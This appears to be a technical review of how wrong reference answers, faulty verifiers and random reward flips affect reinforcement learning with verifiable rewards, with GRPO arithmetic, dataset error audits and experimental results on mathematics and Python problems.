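# How wrong labels damage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and how the damage grows with their share

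## How a reference answer becomes a training signal, and what happens when it is wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to a question, a program compares each with a reference answer stored in the training set, and training makes the matching answers more likely. This removes the need to grade the model's output by hand, but someone still has to supply the reference answers. Developers use the method mostly for mathematics, where the reference answer is a number or a formula, and for programming, where a set of tests takes its place. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, the name comes from the Tülu 3 training recipe of 2024, and the DeepSeek-R1 model made the approach popular.

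Answer keys contain mistakes. Some researchers conclude that an imperfect check is good enough for training, while others conclude that wrong answers ruin it. Gupta and Joshi attribute most of this disagreement to the kind of error each study introduced, since "noise" can mean a wrong answer in the key, a checking program that misreads a right answer, or a reward that an experimenter flipped at random. These errors affect the model in different ways, which can be seen in a single training step.

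### One training step

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model samples a group of complete answers, called rollouts, often eight or sixteen. A verifier, which is a program or model, extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with the reference answer, or label. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

GRPO then converts rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how well a rollout did compared with the other rollouts for the same question. In the form that Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, use, the advantage of rollout i is

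Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the rollout's reward, μ the mean reward of the group and σ the group's standard deviation (plus a tiny constant, so that the program never divides by zero). Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and rollouts with a negative one less likely.

The last part of the step limits how far the model moves. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout, let w be the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. GRPO maximises the average of

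min( w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where the clip function holds w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, a token in a rewarded rollout brings no further gain once it is 20% more likely than before, and a token in a penalised rollout brings none once it is 20% less likely. Some versions also charge the model for drifting away from its starting point. The reference answer enters this whole calculation once, through the rewards, and every later stage takes the rewards as given.

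### Eight rollouts under four answer keys

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12. Of eight rollouts, four end in 12, two in 15, one in 9 and one in 20. Their advantages depend on the reference answer recorded in the training set.

| Reference answer | Matching rollouts | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each other rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (right) | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 (wrong) | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
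| 9 (wrong) | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 31 (wrong) | 0 | no match | 0 |

With the right label, half the group earns a reward. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out at +1 and −1. With the label 15 the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.43. The two rollouts that ended in 15 therefore get 0.75 / 0.43 = +1.73. The other six get −0.58, and the four correct ones are among them. The model learns to say 15 more often and 12 less often, and the correct rollouts fare no better than the stray 9 and 20. (These figures use the standard deviation over all eight rollouts, as in the formula of Yang and colleagues. A program that divides by seven instead of eight inside the standard deviation gets values about 6% smaller.)

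The advantages in the table depend on the share p of the group that matches the label. Each match gets +√((1 − p)/p) and each of the others gets −√(p/(1 − p)). Rarer matches get larger advantages, so the single 9 under the label 9 gets more than any individual correct rollout under the label 12. This is useful when the label is sound, because a rare success on a hard problem deserves attention, but a rare wrong answer that happens to match a wrong label gets the same treatment. The advantages of all matching rollouts add up to 4.0 under the label 12, 3.5 under 15 and 2.6 under 9, so a wrong label can influence the model nearly as strongly as a right one. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by σ, narrows the gap between individual rollouts. The lone 9 would get 0.875 and each correct 12 would get 0.5.

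In the last row, none of the sampled answers is 31, so all rewards and advantages are 0, and the question uses compute for sampling but contributes nothing to the update. Ordinary supervised training would still train the model towards the written label, whether or not the model would ever have produced it. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish active wrong labels, which the model sometimes produces, from inactive ones, which it never does. The lack of an update does not prove that a label is wrong, however, because a question that the model always gets right, or one that is too hard for it, also yields eight equal rewards.

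### Wrong labels, faulty verifiers and random flips

A false positive is a wrong rollout that earns a reward, and a false negative is a correct rollout that does not. In a group of eight rollouts, the label 15 causes two false positives and four false negatives, while the label 31 causes only the four false negatives.

The same errors can arise when the label is right. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) distinguishes annotation errors, where the stored answer is incorrect, from verifier errors, where the comparison goes wrong. In the standard example of a verifier error, the stored answer is 1/2 and the rollout ends in 0.5, and a program that compares strings treats them as different answers.

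Such failures are common and often trivial. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning and ran the results through four widely used checker configurations. The strictest accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on about half the rewrites. Conversions between fractions and decimals caused some of the rejections, but for one library's default setting, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) list further cases from mathematics training code, including checkers that read only the first or only the last boxed answer, and checkers that reject 5, 3, 4 when the reference answer is 3, 4, 5 and the order does not matter.

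Rule-based checkers of this kind err mostly by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report a precision of at least 0.99, so nearly everything the rules accept is correct, but an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93, which means the rules miss 7 to 14% of correct answers. There are exceptions, such as one of Xin's four checkers, which allowed a relative error of one in ten thousand and so accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

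The direction of the error matters a good deal for training. In the same example with the right label, 12, a verifier might reject two of the four correct rollouts because they end in a full stop. Two rollouts still match, so the advantages are again +1.73 for each match and −0.58 for each of the others. But both matches are now correct, and the advantages of the four rollouts that answered 12 add up to +2.3, compared with −2.3 under the wrong label 15. A verifier that is too strict wastes part of the signal and teaches the model some punctuation habits, whereas a wrong label that the model can produce reverses the signal.

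Questions with several right answers fall between the two categories. If both 5 and 13 solve an equation but the key lists only 5, the key is correct but incomplete, and a rollout that ends in 13 is marked wrong. Zhu and Kang treat this as an annotation error. A more careful comparison would still reject 13 because it does not equal the listed answer.

Many experiments use a third kind of error, the random reward flip, in which the labels and verifier are correct but the experimenter reverses each rollout's reward with a fixed probability. At a flip rate of 20%, a correct rollout earns a reward 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The theory of random flips uses the difference between these two rates, here 0.6, which is called Youden's index. A single group of rollouts may favor a wrong answer, but over many rollouts the correct answer earns more reward on average. By contrast,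 a wrong label is fixed for its question, so it causes the correct answer to be marked wrong in every group and on every pass through the data, and sampling more rollouts does not average out the error. Zhu and Kang object to random flips as a model of practice because the usual verifiers follow deterministic rules and return the same verdict each time they see the same answer.

The noise share ρ is the fraction of training questions whose reference answer is wrong. The fraction of rewards that are wrong can be quite different. In the example, six of eight rollouts get the wrong reward when the label is 15, and four do when it is 31. If the model cannot solve a question and never produces its wrong label, none of the rewards are wrong, because every rollout deserves its 0. Two experiments with the same ρ can therefore have very different fractions of wrong rewards, depending on how the experimenters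 chose the wrong answers and how strong the model is.

Two more terms come up in nearly every experiment. A format reward is given for the form of the output, such as putting the final answer in a box, whether or not the answer is correct. This makes it a useful baseline. A model that gains no more from labelled data than from a format reward has probably learned little from the labels. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a question in half of its attempts has a pass@1 of 0.5 on it and a pass@8 above 0.99. Training can raise pass@1 by making the model more consistent on problems it already solves occasionally, while leaving pass@k at large k unchanged or lower. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that, even before reinforcement learning, many base models solve nearly every question in two popular mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME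 2024, when given 1,024 attempts.

### Where wrong labels come from

Some wrong labels are human errors in solving, copying or formatting. *ASyMOB* (2025), a paper on testing symbolic algebra, notes one in the OlympiadBench collection. The problem asks for y as a function of x, and the worked solution correctly arrives at ½√x, but the final answer on file is "½, √x", and the stray comma keeps a right answer from matching. Other wrong labels come from language models that are used to write questions or solutions in bulk. These are a particular worry because different models often make the same mistakes. And some questions have more right answers than the key lists. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro look for missing valid answers in a set of competition-style problems that a smaller model had supposedly failed, and it found them for 9.0% of the items. That set over-represents the problem, because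 a right answer that is missing from the key gets counted as a failure.

A mistake in one upstream collection can also end up in many training sets. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced 1.45 million mathematics training items back to their origins and could assign over 99.7% of them to 20 original sources. Most datasets were filtered or rewritten versions of the same material. The largest sources are school exercises and olympiad problems, while synthetic or partly synthetic collections supply about 31% of the items. Huang and colleagues did not measure how many answers are wrong, but their result means that studies on differently named datasets may share the same bad labels.

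### Error rates in mathematics

Measured label error rates for mathematics range from about 1% to roughly 15%, with the lowest rates in test sets, which get more scrutiny than training sets. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 problems from the test set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The check began with problems where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the answer key, so it would have missed any problem where o3 made the same mistake as the key. *ASyMOB* cites earlier work that puts labelling and formatting errors at up to 5 to 10% in mathematics benchmarks generally.

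The training sets that have been checked look worse. *RREDCoT* (2026), a paper on distributing rewards over the parts of a solution, describes a manual inspection of open-rs, a set of 7,000 problems compiled from collections that were mostly supposed to be curated already. The inspection found an error rate of 15, presumably per cent. Among the questions that were tagged "Hard", looked easy and had no worked solution, almost all had a wrong reference answer. They may well have seemed hard only because no correct solution could match that answer. For PRM800K, a dataset of human verdicts on individual solution steps, Gupta and Joshi cite a figure of about 20% wrong labels, though these are wrong verdicts on steps, not wrong final answers.

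A cheaper approach is to have strong models answer the questions and compare their answers with the stored ones. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which presents a model for science and mathematics problems, found wrong and inconsistent answers in its data and had a 120-billion-parameter model solve every question. That model reproduced about 80% of the stored answers on the first attempt and another 8% in four further attempts at the rest. The remaining 12% is not an error rate, because it includes questions that were too hard for the checking model as well as wrong labels. Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied a similar filter to candidate problems from DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR, two of the most common RLVR training sets. They kept a problem only if at least one of two stronger models could reproduce its answer in two attempts.

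Filters of this sort discard labels that no model produces, but by the arithmetic above, most of these would have given zero advantage anyway. A wrong label that matches a common model mistake can still pass, and is more likely to pass when the filter allows more attempts.

### Error rates in code

In programming, the tests serve as both the label and the verifier. A test suite that omits a difficult case accepts wrong programs, and one with an invalid or over-specific test rejects correct programs. The rates below are shares of programs misjudged, so they are not values of ρ.

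*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared four collections of competitive programming problems on 2,000 problems, using submitted programs already known to be right or wrong. Half of the problems have a single expected output, while the rest accept several and need a special checking program.

| Test suite | Wrong programs accepted, single output | Wrong programs accepted, several outputs | Correct programs rejected, single output | Correct programs rejected, several outputs |
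|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 23.7% | 22.3% | 1.0% | 15.3% |
| HardTests | 20.8% | 24.6% | 1.7% | 13.4% |
| TACO | 16.3% | 14.5% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 14.3% | 16.0% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

These figures understate the errors in the older collections, because Shi and colleagues first removed every test whose input broke the problem's own rules, including 28.6% of the tests in CodeContests. *CodeContests+* (2025), which introduced the repaired version, also reports that many incorrect tests cause meaningless outputs and crashes. *CodeContests-O* (2026) found that the CodeContests tests reject 14.8% of correct programs and accept 18.5% of wrong ones. Shi and colleagues used a different sample and different filters, but they also found that the tests accept roughly a fifth of wrong programs. Hand-written reference solutions contain errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite an error rate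 of 11% for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The rate is even higher for database queries, where Zhu and Kang corrected 62% of a sample from the BIRD dataset.

The most detailed audit of a training set examined SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks from public software projects. Each task gives the model a written issue and a copy of the code, and hidden tests decide the reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge each check that a fix must pass. They counted a suspected error only if a model could write an alternative fix that followed the issue but failed the tests. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, or 55%, had a test that rejected correct fixes. Both models upheld the verdict for 963 of them, or 48% of all tasks. The tests also often accepted bad fixes. Of 1,854 distinct fixes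 that passed, 26.1% broke something that had worked before, and the audit could not settle another 37.3%. The counts of tasks that reject correct fixes depend on the models' opinion of whether an alternative fix is a reasonable reading of the issue. When two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspect checks without seeing the verdicts, both agreed with the models on 33.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the faulty tasks while training a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a sample of 512 tasks, and the results closely match the eight-rollout example. Of the tasks that the model never solved before training, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The faulty never-solved tasks made up 11.1% of the groups in training but only 0.9% of the groups with unequal rewards, which are the only groups that update the model. The faulty tasks that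 it sometimes solved made up 16.6% of the sample and 19.5% of the groups with unequal rewards. In one of them, the issue asked for a deprecation warning without specifying the wording, but the hidden test accepted only the original developers' exact sentence. All eight rollouts added a warning. The two that happened to reproduce the sentence passed, while four others failed only that test.

Dropping the tasks that a model never solves is a common precaution. Here it removed 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the groups through which faulty tasks influenced the model, and it did not improve the average score on two held-out tests over training on the original sample. Models trained on audited tasks of matched difficulty scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on those tests than models trained on the original sample. The size of that advantage is uncertain because each training set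 had only three runs, and the runs overlapped somewhat on each test.

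## Rewards flipped at random: when noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Random reward flips are the easiest errors to analyse, because they follow no pattern that a model could learn. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how such flips affect GRPO and tests the result on programming problems. It finds that the sign of Youden's index determines whether noisy rewards only slow training down or also change where it ends. The model still learns if the index is positive, but gets worse with training if it is negative.

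### The gap between correct and wrong rollouts

Consider a single question, and let p now stand for the probability that a rollout gets it wrong. An error-free checker judges each rollout, and chance then corrupts some of the verdicts. Let FNR be the rate of false negatives among correct rollouts and FPR the rate of false positives among wrong ones. Youden's index is then

J = (1 − FNR) − FPR = 1 − FPR − FNR

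A verifier that never errs has J = 1. One that accepts everything or decides by coin toss has J = 0, because it rewards correct and wrong rollouts at the same rate. If J is negative, the verifier rewards wrong rollouts more often than correct ones.

The derivation starts with the average reward for the question, q. Correct rollouts make up a share 1 − p of the total and wrong ones a share p, so

q = (1 − p)(1 − FNR) + p·FPR = (1 − FNR) − J·p

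Because each reward is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)). If the group is large enough for its own mean and standard deviation to match q and σ, the average GRPO advantages are

correct rollout: (1 − FNR − q) / σ(p) = J·p / σ(p)

wrong rollout: (FPR − q) / σ(p) = −J·(1 − p) / σ(p)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives a gap of J/σ(p). For a model that is right half the time, with 20% of rewards flipped in each direction, J is 0.6 and σ is 0.5. A correct rollout then has an average advantage of +0.6 and a wrong one has −0.6, so the gap is 1.2, compared with 2 for clean rewards.

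### The equation for p

To turn advantages into a change in p, Rad and colleagues first reduce the model to one adjustable number z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so that raising z makes wrong answers more likely. A policy-gradient step moves z by the average of each rollout's advantage times the slope of its log-probability. That slope is 1 − p for a wrong rollout and −p for a correct one. Weighting each kind of rollout by how often it occurs gives

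p·(1 − p)·(−J(1 − p)/σ(p)) + (1 − p)·(−p)·(J·p/σ(p)) = −p(1 − p)·J/σ(p)

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which brings in the same factor again. With η for the learning rate and t for the number of training steps, the result is

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, or zero at the extremes, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. When J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model eventually answers correctly every time. When J is zero, the average update is zero and the model changes only through chance in sampling. When J is below zero, p rises towards 1. Rad and colleagues compare the switch at J = 0 to a phase transition in physics. The model's starting accuracy doesn't affect the direction. By this equation, a model that is right 1% of the time will improve if J = 0.05, and a model that is right 99% of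 the time will decline if J = −0.05, though both will change very slowly.

With clean rewards, or with equal error rates in both directions, accuracy changes fastest on questions that the model gets right half the time (p = 1/2). One-sided errors move the point of fastest change slightly. At J = 0.3, it is at about p = 0.56 if all the errors are false negatives and about p = 0.44 if all are false positives.

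A real model can be right or wrong in many ways, so Rad and colleagues also derive a version in which rollouts fall into recurring solution paths, or "reasoning modes". The equation for p then gains a positive factor, which changes how fast p moves but not its direction. This factor is the sum of the squared shares of the correct modes among correct rollouts, plus the same sum for the wrong modes. When J is positive, the version predicts that the most common correct mode displaces the others, while the wrong modes even out. For example, if three correct modes have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their squares add up to 0.46, and only a mode with a share above 0.46 grows. When J is negative, the correct modes even out instead, and the model's errors concentrate on its most common mistake.

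### "Rate, not fate"

For any J above zero, the equation leads to the same place, p = 0. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate": noise costs time but leaves the final accuracy unchanged. They estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training on clean rewards. (Their formula prints the ratio of the speeds as 1/J, but 1/J is the ratio of the times.)

The factor of two is exact only where σ is the same with and without noise, for example at p = 1/2 with equal error rates. Elsewhere the delay can be much longer. Suppose 25% of correct answers are marked wrong and 25% of wrong answers are marked correct, so J = 0.5. If we solve the equation numerically from p = 0.5, the noisy run takes about 4.9 times as many steps as a clean run to bring p down to 0.01, and about 14 times as many to reach 0.001.

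The delay keeps growing because false negatives change the last stretch of training. With clean rewards, σ shrinks as the model approaches perfection, and dividing by a small σ amplifies the few contrasts that remain. With false negatives, σ cannot shrink to zero, because even a model that is always right keeps losing some of its rewards. It settles at σ₀ = √(FNR(1 − FNR)). Near p = 0 the equation becomes

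dp/dt ≈ −η·(J/σ₀)·p², with the solution p ≈ σ₀ / (η·J·t)

Without false negatives, σ is close to √(J·p) near the end, and

dp/dt ≈ −η·√J·p^(3/2), with the solution p ≈ 4 / (η²·J·t²)

Doubling the number of steps therefore halves the remaining error when there are false negatives and quarters it when there are none. With only false positives, the error still shrinks as 1/t², because a nearly perfect model produces few wrong rollouts for a verifier to reward by mistake. "Rate, not fate" thus applies to unlimited training, since with a fixed budget, slow learning can look the same as a lower maximum accuracy.

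### What a KL penalty changes

The penalty that some versions of GRPO charge for drifting from a reference model, usually the model's own starting point, is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In its simplest form it adds this term to dp/dt:

−β·p(1 − p)·[ log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p_ref/(1 − p_ref)) ]

Here β is the strength of the penalty and p_ref is the reference model's probability of a wrong answer. The penalty pulls p back towards p_ref. The logarithm grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, so near either extreme the penalty outweighs the reward, and p settles in between. If J is negative, p settles above p_ref but below 1, so the model gets worse without collapsing completely. If J = 0, p stays at p_ref.

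The same pull also acts on a model that is learning. For a positive J, p settles between 0 and p_ref, and since random flips always reduce the gap J/σ(p), a noisy run settles at a higher p than a clean one. If the reference model is wrong 87% of the time and η is ten times β, the equation gives a final share of about 15% wrong answers with clean rewards and about 38% when a quarter of the rewards flip in each direction. So with a KL penalty, noise affects the final error rate as well as the speed of learning. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude in their review that random errors mostly slow learning but also lower the final accuracy under a KL penalty or a fixed training budget.

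### The test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. They held back another 594 problems for evaluation. A program ran the tests on each rollout and flipped the verdict at random, at the rates set for that run. They used eight rollouts per group and no KL penalty, and trained for 1,410 steps (two passes through the data). Each figure for a trained model in the table is an average over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt.

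| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Pass@1 after training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changed around J = 0, as the theory predicts. Accuracy rose in every setting with a positive J, even when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs. At J = 0 it changed by only 0.6 points, or three to four problems out of 594. At J = −0.1 the model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. Rad and colleagues suspect that the length limit on answers also contributed to this loss. The model may have written longer answers as it deteriorated, and the training software gives zero reward to any answer cut off at the limit.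 That would add false negatives and push J further below zero.

The evidence for "rate, not fate" is much weaker. All the curves with a positive J were rising, but they had reached different levels when training stopped after 1,410 steps, which was too short to show whether they would have met. The theory's endpoint is a model that solves every training question every time, and even the clean run solved only about a fifth of the held-out problems. Rad and colleagues accept this and say they remain agnostic about the long-run behaviour.

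The end of training is easier to study on an easier task. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add long decimal numbers for 500 steps. With a clean verifier, both models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. Random false positives or false negatives, at rates of 20% and 50%, delayed the rise but left final accuracy at a similar level, though Gupta and Joshi read the OLMo run with 50% false negatives as ending lower. The next section describes experiments on mathematics problems in which some gaps also remained despite added computation.

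### Why false negatives did less harm at J = 0.3

The two settings with J = 0.3 should move the model in the same direction, and they did. But the runs with only false negatives reached 15.98%, compared with 14.64% for the runs with only false positives, a difference of about eight held-out problems. Rad and colleagues link this difference to how error falls late in training, as 1/t² in one case and 1/t in the other.

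The tails imply the opposite result. Training without false negatives has the faster 1/t² tail, so the runs with only false positives should have finished ahead. The tails also apply to a model that is nearly always right, while these models still failed on more than 80% of the held-out problems.

The gap J/σ(p) offers a better explanation, though Rad and colleagues do not draw this inference themselves. Two settings with the same J can have different values of σ, and the one with the smaller σ has the larger gap and learns faster. For errors of only one kind,

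only false negatives: σ² = J(1 − p)·(1 − J(1 − p))

only false positives: σ² = J·p·(1 − J·p)

The first minus the second is J(1 − J)(1 − 2p). For J between 0 and 1, this is positive when p is below 1/2, zero at 1/2 and negative above it. False negatives are therefore less harmful than false positives on questions that the model usually gets wrong, and more harmful on questions that it usually gets right.

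The model in this experiment started with an accuracy of 12.8%, so it was usually wrong, and p was 0.872. If the only errors are false negatives, at a rate of 70%, just 3.8% of rollouts earn a reward, all of them correct programs. Because rewards are rare, σ is only 0.19 and J/σ is about 1.56. If the only errors are false positives at the same rate, 74% of rollouts earn a reward, most of them wrong, σ is 0.44 and J/σ is about 0.68. By the equation, the model initially learns 2.3 times as fast with false negatives as with false positives. At an accuracy of 87.2%, the two values of J/σ would be swapped.

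That ratio is probably too large, because the formula assumes large groups and the experiment used groups of eight. When only 3.8% of rollouts are rewarded, all eight get zero in 73% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. With only false positives, the rewards are all equal in 9% of groups. Averaging the GRPO advantages over every possible pattern of eight rewards, again at an accuracy of 12.8%, gives the effect of group size.

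| Setting | Gap in very large groups, J/σ | Gap in groups of eight | Gain in pass@1, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| J = 1, no errors | 2.99 | 2.26 | +8.0 |
| J = 0.7, both kinds of error | 1.54 | 1.38 | +5.8 |
| J = 0.3, only false negatives | 1.56 | 0.75 | +3.2 |
| J = 0.3, only false positives | 0.68 | 0.60 | +1.8 |

The large-group formula gives nearly the same gap for J = 0.7 as for J = 0.3 with false negatives, although the results in those two settings differed by 2.6 points. The calculation for groups of eight puts all four settings in the order that Rad and colleagues observed. It still favours false negatives over false positives at J = 0.3, but by a factor of about 1.25. The crossover stays at p = 1/2 for any group size, because swapping the two error types has the same effect as swapping p and 1 − p.

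This account is rough because it treats every question as if the model solved it 12.8% of the time. In practice, the model almost never solves some questions and solves others about half the time. The factor p²(1 − p)² gives the most weight to questions with p near 1/2, where the two error types do about equal harm. The advantage of false negatives must then come from questions the model solves less than half the time, which are probably the majority for a model this weak.

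Rad and colleagues advise practitioners that false positives are "especially dangerous". According to the equation, this holds when the training questions are hard for the model, but false negatives should do more harm once the model already solves most of them. Their experiment cannot test this reversal, because accuracy never came near one half. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a paper on how models explore different answers, has results closer to the crossover. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks after clean GRPO training, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives. J is 0.9 in both noisy settings, and the equation gives them almost identical gaps at accuracies near one half. The larger loss from false positives must therefore have another cause, unless the training questions were considerably harder for the model than the benchmarks.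 It could also be partly chance, since the difference is only one point between averages over three runs.

### What the theory assumes

The derivation depends on the flips being independent, so that an error on one rollout makes an error on the next no more likely. This matters because GRPO compares rollouts within a group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, consider what happens when all rollouts in a group share the same errors. If one random draw decides whether the verifier inverts the whole group, every advantage either keeps its value or changes sign, and the ranking of the rollouts stays intact or turns upside down. If the draws for false negatives and false positives are separate, but each still applies to the whole group, there are three possible outcomes:

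- the advantages are unchanged, with probability (1 − FNR)(1 − FPR);
- they all change sign, with probability FNR·FPR;
- they all become zero, in the remaining cases.

The average advantage is then exactly J times the clean one. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change any of the three probabilities, so by this calculation the two settings at J = 0.3 would have done equally well if the errors had been shared across each group.

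Plesner and colleagues also compared shared and separate flips by training Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. The score was the average reward on held-out problems, based on the share of unit tests that a program passes. The best score was 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.891 when test results were inverted for 10% of whole groups, and 0.864 when they were inverted for 10% of individual rollouts. J is 0.8 in both noisy settings, but the score fell about four times as much with separate flips. That comparison relies on six runs with group flips and only two with individual flips.

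Real verifier errors lie somewhere between these cases. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) checked 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model and found a correlation of 0.53 between the errors in a group. By the usual statistical conversion, eight answers with that correlation carry as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the question, which all eight answers share. Errors can also recur over time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) raises the concern that incomplete test suites accept the same wrong programs every time they appear. A model can learn to produce such programs, and Egashira and colleagues found that J does not predict what happens once it does.

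The theory also treats each question separately, as if it had its own small model and its own J. In a real model, all questions share the same parameters, so progress on one can help or hurt another, and the equation has no term for this. The theory also does not cover performance on held-out problems, which the Python experiment measured. A positive average J does not guarantee a positive J on every question. A verifier may be accurate on most of the training set but misleading on the rest, and a wrong label makes J zero or negative on its own question regardless of the other labels.

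Finally, the model can improve on a question only if it already gets it right some of the time. If p is 1, the factor (1 − p)² is zero and p never changes, even with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can make existing solution methods more frequent but cannot reliably create methods the model never samples. For a question the model almost never solves, the equation gives a rate of improvement close to zero for any positive J, so a failure to improve on such questions is weak evidence that the rewards were noisy.

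## Random flips in mathematics, extra computation and repeated verifier errors

The runs on Python problems ended while accuracy was still rising, so they could not show whether noise lowers the final score. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, had already trained models on mathematics until their scores levelled off. Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, lost less than four points when they inverted the rewards on 40% of questions. Two experiments from 2026 show the limits of this tolerance.

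### Inverted rewards for whole questions

Lv and colleagues trained on 57,000 mathematics problems, with four rollouts per question and no KL penalty. For each question, they inverted the rewards of all four rollouts together with probability f. Both error rates therefore equal f, so J = 1 − 2f.

| Questions with inverted rewards | J | Best accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 75.85% |
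| 10% | 0.8 | comparable with 0% |
| 20% | 0.6 | comparable with 0% |
| 30% | 0.4 | comparable with 0% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 72.02% |
| 50% | 0.0 | training fails |

Lv and colleagues give exact scores only for the clean run and the run with 40% flips, and these are each run's peak scores. Scores fluctuated more on two harder tests, GPQA (science questions) and AIME 2024 (competition problems), where the run with 20% flips peaked higher than the clean run. Lv and colleagues describe the 50% run as a collapse. Gupta and Joshi interpret it as a failure to learn, which the theory predicts at J = 0.

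The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), not GRPO. In PPO a second model, the critic, predicts the reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction. With flip rate f, a correct rollout receives an average reward of 1 − f and a wrong one receives f. The critic's prediction cancels when one average advantage is subtracted from the other, so the gap between them is 1 − 2f, or J. The sign of J should therefore matter in PPO as well, though the size of the gap doesn't depend on the group's standard deviation as it does in GRPO.

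The theory does not explain why training was so fast. At J = 0.2, a model that is right half the time should need about five times as many steps as with clean rewards. Yet the scores levelled off within 150 steps, and Lv and colleagues describe the 40% run as converging quickly.

A second experiment suggests a reason. Lv and colleagues collected 40 phrases such as "First I need to" from the outputs of the model trained on clean rewards. They then trained a new model without checking its answers, giving it a reward of 0.025 for each of these phrases in its output, minus a penalty for repetition. Its score on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21% and later declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it reached the length limit, sometimes after it had already found the right answer.

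The untrained model scored 4.82%, so clean training added 71.0 points, training with 40% flips added 67.2, and the phrase reward added 65.4. Most of the improvement therefore did not require checking answers. Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly brings out reasoning habits the model acquired earlier. The low starting score probably also reflects how the model presented its answers. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the same model scored 85.4% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. MATH-500 is harder, but a drop from 85% to 5% is too large for difficulty alone to explain.

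The phrase reward is a harder baseline to beat than the untrained model. Clean rewards beat it by 5.6 points, and rewards with 40% flips beat it by 1.8. By that measure, the flips removed about two thirds of the gain from the answer key. This estimate is rough because it compares the peaks of individual runs, and because the phrases came from a model that had learned from correct answers.

Tolerance to flips also depended on the model. Qwen2.5-3B tolerated a 40% flip rate but learned more slowly than the 7B model. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 at a flip rate of 30%, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts slow improvement. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning. A low starting score cannot fully explain the drop, because Qwen2.5-7B started at about 5%.

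In the Python runs where Plesner and colleagues inverted whole groups, Qwen3 8B's average score over two late evaluations stayed within one point of the clean score of 0.890 at flip rates up to 20%, and fell 2.0 points below it at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these losses. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40% the score dropped substantially, so the small loss that Lv and colleagues saw at that rate does not hold for every task.

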